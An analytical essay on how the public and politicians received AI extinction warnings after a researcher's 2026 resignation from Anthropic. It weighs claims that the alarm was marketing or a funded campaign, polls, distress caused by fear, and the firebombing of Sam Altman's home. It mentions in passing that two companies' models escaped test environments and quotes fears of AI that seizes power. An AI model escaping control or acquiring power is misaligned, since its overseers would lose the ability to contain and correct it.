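Trust became a public issue on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

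Industry insiders had issued public warnings before, and several safety researchers had already left both companies. But some of Coxon's colleagues, including Evan Hubinger, agreed with him while still working at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. Amodei's essay followed within days and called on companies and countries to work together to "pace" the most advanced AI. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea.

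Dozens of members of Congress quickly called for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Politicians were more ready to respond because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that summer, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from test environments.

On 14 September President Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and told a summit of technology executives by phone that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026) points out in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation and climate change.

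### Marketing, distraction or a funded campaign

Critics on the left and the right had already decided that the alarm served somebody's interests, but they disagreed about whose.

Some people repeated the old suspicion that the episode was marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which public worry leads to regulation so expensive that only today's biggest companies can comply. Musk, who owns an AI company, called the episode a "psy op" that someone had prepared for a long time. A few days later, he was among the executives asking for a slowdown.

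Some facts fit poorly with the theory that the warnings are marketing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, suspects that they may be hype to attract investment, but notes that AI stocks fell in the days after them. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest. But a company could still gain in the long run from looking responsible, even if share prices fall for a week.

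Lennard's main complaint is that talk of extinction, whether or not the executives believe it, lets them avoid questions about harms that already exist. She argues that it came just as Americans were organising against data centres and AI in classrooms. A year earlier, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) similarly argued that extinction seems a politically neutral subject because almost everyone is against it, but that it draws attention away from present harms, which are harder to count, and towards imagined catastrophes with huge numbers attached. Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on ordinary readers, but they didn't study officials or editors.

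Others saw a funded campaign, a charge that was nearly a year old. In the autumn of 2025, David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune describes as a supposed shadow network of groups funded by effective altruist billionaires. After Coxon resigned, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Parker Thayer, a researcher whom Ough quotes, found that accounts of people who already feared extinction had spread Coxon's posts in the crucial first minutes. He also pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who fund many of the groups that warn about AI, have invested in Anthropic.

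Thayer's finding about the first few minutes is weak evidence of a plot, because people who have believed something for years will share it when an insider says it, whether or not anyone is paying them. The investments are a stronger argument. Moskovitz and Tallinn may have bought shares, as they would say, to help steer a company that promised to be more careful than its rivals, but they also stand to make money if it succeeds.

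In October 2025, safety groups responded to these charges by telling Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, that Sacks and OpenAI's Jason Kwon were trying to intimidate their critics. Perhaps they were, but an accusation meant to intimidate can still be true, so this doesn't answer the charge.

The second answer is that the accusers are running a campaign too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted the attacks into nine kinds, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", and found that each kind became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, the AI industry or political groups the industry funds.

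Johnston concedes that the groups warning about AI are well funded and deserve scepticism, and that some of the attackers had no known ties to the industry. His method has the same weakness as Thayer's. He searched for accounts pushing one side's story and found that many of the people behind them knew each other, which would probably be true of the other side as well. To show that the backlash was more organised than the alarm, he would have had to study both in the same way.

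### How much a motive should count

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and then a researcher with nothing to gain raises the alarm. The listener believes that such a researcher would do this 80% of the time if the danger were serious and 20% of the time if it weren't. The listener should now put the chance of serious danger at about 31%.

Now suppose that the researcher does gain from alarm, and would raise it 60% of the time even if there were little danger. Her warning should then raise the listener's estimate of the chance of danger only from 10% to about 13%. If she would give the same warning equally often whatever the truth, it is worthless as evidence, and the listener should stay at 10%. But her motive to exaggerate is never by itself a reason to go below 10%, because it can't turn a warning into evidence of safety.

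A danger can be real even if someone profits from fear of it, as insurance companies profit from fear of fire. People who call alarm about existential risks a psy op often show that someone benefits from the fear and then talk as if they had shown that there is nothing to fear.

Financial interests are also a reason to discount people who say that everything is fine. According to Gizmodo (2025), the New York Times counted more than 430 investments in crypto and AI companies when it examined Sacks's conflicts of interest. In September 2026 he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He may be right, but someone who ignores Amodei because of his shares should ignore Sacks too, and will then know roughly as much about the danger as before either of them spoke.

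Critics of a warning make a stronger case when they show that the speaker knows less than the audience assumes. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI, does this in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He accepts that Coxon's fear is heartfelt, but says that Coxon already feared extinction, and belonged to a network of people who shared that fear, before he worked at either company. Many people probably assumed that something Coxon saw at work had changed his mind. If Goertzel is right, Coxon may have held the same opinion all along, which makes him no less sincere but makes his resignation weaker evidence of what goes on inside Anthropic.

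In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists assume the people who build AI must be the best judges of where it leads. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball is right that she missed a chance to ask how anyone arrives at such a figure. He also says that the industry has "groomed" the public to react this way, which might explain why people believe the warnings but doesn't show whether the warnings are true.

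Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down if they are so worried. It's a good question, because people's actions are often better evidence of what they believe than their words. The companies can reply that whoever slows down alone loses to a less careful rival. Both companies had also paused some of their evaluations that summer after their models escaped. Still, a company that keeps hiring while saying it might kill everyone can't expect people to take its word for it.

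Critics can disagree with the warnings without mentioning motives. Franzen, a technology journalist, argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could use other AI systems to fight back. Many researchers would reject the first claim, since clever people aren't always kind. They can answer it with reasons, which nobody can do when a critic simply calls the warnings a "psyop".

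### Polls before and after September

Most polls taken after Coxon's resignation found that a large majority of Americans were worried about human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

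It is harder to say how much of this was new. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm aligned with the Democrats, found on 9 September that 64% of respondents thought AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. A Bloomberg journalist said the firm's data showed attitudes shifting by a year's worth in one week. But the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had criticised the firm that March for asking leading questions about AI.

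Broader opinions of AI hardly moved. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), close to the 63% YouGov found in July. The July result also matches the 71% in an earlier poll from May, YouGov (2026), if the roughly 11% who chose none of the three answers in July are excluded, since everyone in the May figures chose one.

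The public may therefore have become more afraid of extinction without changing its view of AI in general. That would be a larger effect than *The Day After* had on fear of nuclear war, but the AI warnings were also reinforced by the escape of two AI models and statements from several company heads, while the film had no comparable support.

Trust in the leaders of AI companies was low in both August and late September 2026. In August, a survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 found that more than three in four didn't trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). At the end of September, 74% of all adults told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The age groups and questions differ, so these figures can't show whether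 trust fell during September, though it had little room to fall. Nearly three in four people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll also said technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm, as International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports.

If 73% are concerned about survival and 74% distrust the companies' leaders, at least 47% of the country must distrust those leaders while sharing a fear they have voiced. Either these people believed someone else, or they reasoned that a danger is worse when the people in charge of it are unreliable. Nobody seems to have asked the public whether it trusts campaign groups, so it is unknown whether ControlAI or the Center for AI Safety gained or lost trust.

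Opinion has clearly split by party. In June 2025, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found almost no difference. That October, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 people and called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". By late September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wide gap:

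| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% |
| May 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% |
| July 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |

The questions differ, so some of the change could come from the wording. But YouGov also compared answers about AI ending humanity over a longer period. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the latest figures at 61% and 44%. Concern therefore rose among liberals but not conservatives during three years of warnings, including the Center for AI Safety's statement.

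Trump's posts probably widened the gap between the parties, but it had already begun to grow by May, and the executives' warnings in July did not move the conservatives Engagious studied. Most of the members of Congress who called for action after Coxon resigned were Democrats, which may have signaled to Republican voters that their party was on the other side. Still, 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, a level of support that required agreement across party lines.

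### A warning from the pandemic

In 2021, as new Covid variants spread, some health professionals called for frightening advertisements. Amy Fairchild and Ronald Bayer, who had defended the use of fear in public health, advised in Undark magazine against running them.

They still thought that hard-hitting campaigns could work on older people and others at high risk, and that the stakes might ethically justify them, but they objected to the timing. Armed protesters had gathered outside health officials' homes, and some groups had turned people against masks by raising fears that the government would take away their freedom. In that climate, they wrote, the public might dismiss a frightening message as "one more example of political manipulation", and trust in officials and scientists could fall further just when the country needed it.

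Fairchild and Bayer gave no figures to support this prediction. It also concerned officials, who have to keep the public's trust for the next epidemic, while a campaign group can close when its work is done. But it fits the events of September 2026 quite well, when a message about a danger to everyone reached a divided country and the president was calling it a hoax within a week.

Fairchild and Bayer wanted health officials to rely on consistent, credible national communication of the science. Campaigners against human extinction would struggle to follow that advice because experts disagree about the science and the national government does not share the campaigners' views.

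## Harm to frightened people and to the people they blame

An alarming message can do harm even if every word is true and the public still trusts the people who sent it. Some readers will lose sleep over it, and in a very large audience someone may decide to hurt the people it blames.

### Worry and impairment

The best-known evidence on distress concerns climate change. In 2021 the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and 75% thought the future was frightening. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

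The question behind that last figure set a low bar, so the figure doesn't imply widespread illness. It counted anyone whose feelings affected at least one of several things, including sleep, concentration and having fun. A student who sometimes couldn't concentrate counted the same as one who had stopped going to school. The psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues used a stricter measure in a study of British adults published in 2022. Over three-quarters were worried about climate change, but only about one in twenty had climate anxiety. The samples differ in age and country, so the measure doesn't account for the whole gap. Still, most people who worry about the climate seem to cope.

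Neither survey can show how much of the distress came from campaigns. In Hickman's survey, young people in India and the Philippines reported harm to their daily lives far more often than those in Britain or the United States. British teenagers probably see at least as many climate campaigns, so heatwaves and typhoons are a more likely cause of the difference. But distress also went along with a belief that governments had betrayed the young, a claim campaigners often make. A campaign could therefore add to the distress of even people who already knew about the danger, by convincing them that nobody in charge cares. To find out, researchers would have to show a campaign to some people and not others, then ask both groups a few weeks later how they were sleeping.

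There is less evidence about distress over AI. The large majority of Americans who told Quinnipiac's pollsters that they were concerned about human survival could include both people who can't sleep and people who rarely think about it. Messages must cause a larger share of the distress about extinction from AI than of the distress about the climate, because nobody has experienced such an extinction and people know about the danger only from campaigners, journalists and company heads. That doesn't by itself mean the messengers did anything wrong, since most patients also learn about a tumour from a doctor.

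### A true warning that nobody asked for

Telling people the truth can wrong them. Someone whose parent had Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder with no cure, has a 50% chance of having inherited it. A test can show whether they did, but many people choose not to take it. If a doctor tested a patient's blood without asking and then told her the result, the patient would have good reason to be angry, even if the result was accurate.

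A public warning about extinction differs from the Huntington's result because extinction concerns everyone, not mainly one patient and her family, and other people need voters to know about it. If one reader had a right never to hear about the danger, nobody could discuss it in public. Voters can also do a little about AI, whereas the patient can't do anything to prevent the disease. The less readers can do, the more a warning resembles the unwanted test result, so frightening people is hardest to justify when they are then given nothing to do.

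People can still object to how someone warns them. Putting up a poster that people can walk past is easier to defend than bringing up extinction at every dinner with a friend who has asked not to hear about it.

The amount of fear matters too. If a million people watch a video about extinction and 1% of them sleep badly for a month, 10,000 people have about 300,000 bad nights between them. If the video lowered the chance of extinction by even one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average, and many people would think that worth the lost sleep. But if extra fear adds as little to persuasion here as it did in the health experiments, a campaigner who makes the video more harrowing than necessary causes more lost sleep for little benefit.

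### Children and people with anxiety disorders

Children can't vote and have little money to give. A ten-year-old who hears that AI may kill everyone by 2030 can do almost nothing about it, and may not understand that a 10% chance of disaster means it probably won't happen. So campaigners have good reason not to aim frightening messages at young children or use them as messengers.

A parent who takes the risk seriously can answer a child's questions honestly by saying that some scientists are worried, that many people are working on the problem and that it isn't the child's job to solve it. A sixteen-year-old who wants to join a campaign is in a different position, since taking part might make her feel less helpless.

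PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* sets out how the group prevents and responds to harm at its events and in its online spaces, and says that minors should be able to take part safely. Rules like these can't protect a child who comes across a frightening clip a stranger shared, so its makers also have to think about who might see it.

People with anxiety disorders can usually understand a probability, but they can't stop thinking about the subject. Someone might check the news about AI for hours and repeatedly ask friends whether everything will be all right. This helps for a few minutes, then makes the next check harder to resist. A campaign can't tailor its public messages to every illness, but its staff can notice when a volunteer says he isn't sleeping and give him a rest instead of another urgent task.

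### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters.

*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to kill Altman, then tried to break the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found him with kerosene, incendiary devices and a document called "Your Last Warning". According to prosecutors, the document called for the killing of AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and admitted to the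 attempt on Altman's life. Newsday (2026) reported that it also discussed "our impending extinction".

He had earlier used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" in a Discord server linked to PauseAI, where he called the development of AI "a race to the grave", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reported that he had also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast about AI, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

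The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm. San Francisco's district attorney added state charges, including attempted murder and attempted arson (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson on 5 May.

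*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might have helped him. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) covers his hearing on 8 July. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of a trial, but his lawyers weren't seeking it for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, so no court had yet tested the prosecutors' account.

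Two days after the fire, police arrested two people over a gunshot near Altman's house. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* treats the gunshot as a second attack by followers of the same movement. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had nothing to do with Altman, so the gunshot is poor evidence about people who fear AI.

### What the campaign groups said

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all other violence. It said the suspect had joined PauseAI's public server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and never held a role or attended an event. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one that seemed ambiguous. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible"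 in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

PauseAI already had rules against violence. Its *Protesters Code of Conduct* makes protesters promise to stay peaceful, obey the law and put "action over doom" by talking about solutions.

Stop AI is a separate group that protests outside AI companies. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, had expelled Stop AI's two founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in protests. One of them, Sam Kirchner, later allegedly assaulted a Stop AI colleague during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. He then disappeared and was still missing in April. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025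 and remains committed to non-violence.

Moreno-Gama had also joined Stop AI's online forum, where he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting there.

### Whether the people who warned are partly responsible

Several critics blamed people who warn of extinction. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the ideas of "the Doomers" have consequences, according to the NonZero Newsletter, and a White House adviser pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their argument could go like this:

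1. Campaigners could foresee that frightening people about extinction would lead someone to violence.
2. Their words contributed to the attack.
3. They could have warned people in a less dangerous way.
4. Therefore, they are partly responsible for the attack.

The first premise is true in a general sense. If one person in fifty million would react to a message with violence, a message that reaches 100 million people will produce two attackers on average, though nobody could predict who. After the threat to OpenAI's offices in November 2025, campaigners also had a specific reason to expect violence.

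But people can foresee the same about angry speech on almost any serious subject, including health insurance. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by an advocate who had phoned AI companies to warn them about Kirchner, argues that movements rarely turn violent because of their ideas alone. It points out that environmentalism, a much older and larger movement than the campaign against AI, has had few saboteurs, and they mostly attacked property. The essay also mentions a worrying exception, the bombing of abortion clinics by people who thought they were preventing murder. That is the closest parallel, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone could reason the same way.

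The second premise is harder to establish. Nirit Weiss-Blatt read the suspect's posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had radicalised him over a long period. He used its language, and he might never have thought of attacking Altman without it. But in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that PauseAI's rhetoric may have influenced the suspect, or he may have joined the server because he already held such views. If the suspect's lawyer is right about the psychosis, he might have fixed on some other danger instead. He also seems to have taken the idea of killing an executive from a case unrelated to AI.

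Helping to spread the belief that AI could cause extinction also isn't enough to make someone partly responsible for the attack. Altman, the victim, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, so by that standard he would be partly responsible too, which is absurd. The critics need to show that some people's speech did something worse than spread this belief.

The third premise is false for someone who only describes the danger. To warn people that AI may kill everyone, a campaigner has to say so. The campaigner can use a calmer voice or give a more careful probability, and often should, but the claim itself is frightening.

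### Naming villains and ruling out lawful remedies

A frightened person needs to believe several more things before violence starts to look reasonable, such as that a particular person is to blame, that stopping him would help and that nothing lawful will work. The third premise is much stronger against speakers who supply those beliefs as well as warning of the danger.

Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone if companies keep developing it, draws roughly the same line. He wants people to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", or saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if the speakers believe it. But he defends saying that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, because that is a claim about cause and effect.

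His rule asks people to hold back some things they sincerely believe, but this conflicts only slightly with honesty, because "murderer" usually implies an intention to kill, which hardly anyone thinks Altman has. "Reckless" would be more accurate, and it leaves room for him to change course. Campaigners still need to be able to blame companies, since voters can't regulate a danger without knowing who is creating it. Coxon's charge that two companies were "gambling with our lives" was harsh, but it concerned what they were doing. Publishing an executive's home address adds nothing to such a criticism and makes an attack easier.

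Telling people that nothing lawful can work is probably the most dangerous of these messages. It removes a desperate person's main practical reason to stick to lawful methods such as writing letters, and a deadline of 2030 makes patience look foolish. Yudkowsky, by contrast, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that only an international treaty restricting the chips used for advanced AI could prevent extinction. He thinks shutting down one company or removing one researcher would hardly change anything, because others would carry on. On this view, killing Altman would be useless as well as wrong.

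Some evidence suggests that violence doesn't win people over. A reader's comment under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, who pooled experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Non-violent protest increased support for the protesters' cause (effect size 0.25), while violent protest had an effect indistinguishable from zero (−0.04). These experiments measured sympathy, so they can't show whether violence sometimes works by intimidating people. But a campaign for an international treaty needs governments to agree, and governments are hard to intimidate with petrol bombs.

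Some critics of the campaigners also tell frightened people that violence makes sense. Mowshowitz collected posts saying that anyone who truly believed AI would kill everyone would be bombing data centres, and that believers who weren't doing so were cowards. The writers probably meant to expose hypocrisy, but believing that a danger is enormous doesn't commit anyone to a method that is wrong and wouldn't work. An unstable reader could also take the taunt literally. If campaigners should foresee how such a reader might respond, so should their critics, who could easily make their point another way.

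### The cost of keeping quiet

Campaigners can reply that if the danger is real, staying silent could lead to far more deaths than one attacker could cause. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants them to stop mentioning extinction, but it doesn't excuse calling people murderers, because campaigners can warn of the danger without doing that.

PauseAI also claims that without peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, similarly told Goldman that the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who broke machinery, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. PauseAI's claim is plausible and fits the evidence that people need something useful to do with their fear, but it is also convenient for PauseAI, and nobody has tested it. The suspect had a peaceful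 movement available for two years and, by PauseAI's account, never took part in a campaign.

Someone angry about AI for other reasons might have targeted Altman anyway. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) describes a hostility to AI that is less extreme but much more widespread than the fear of extinction. If campaigners stopped their warnings, people would still be angry about jobs or data centres, and the heads of AI companies would still say publicly that their product might kill everyone.

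Campaigners can watch for people who are getting desperate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a statement that "preventing radicalization needs to be an active, ongoing effort", though it would be wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack. Stop AI's moderators gave the suspect the right answer when he asked about violence, but a ban or a firm "yes" mainly protects the forum, and the man goes somewhere else. Someone could have asked him privately why he wanted to know. It is much less clear that anyone should have called the police, because most people who ask such a question never hurt anybody.
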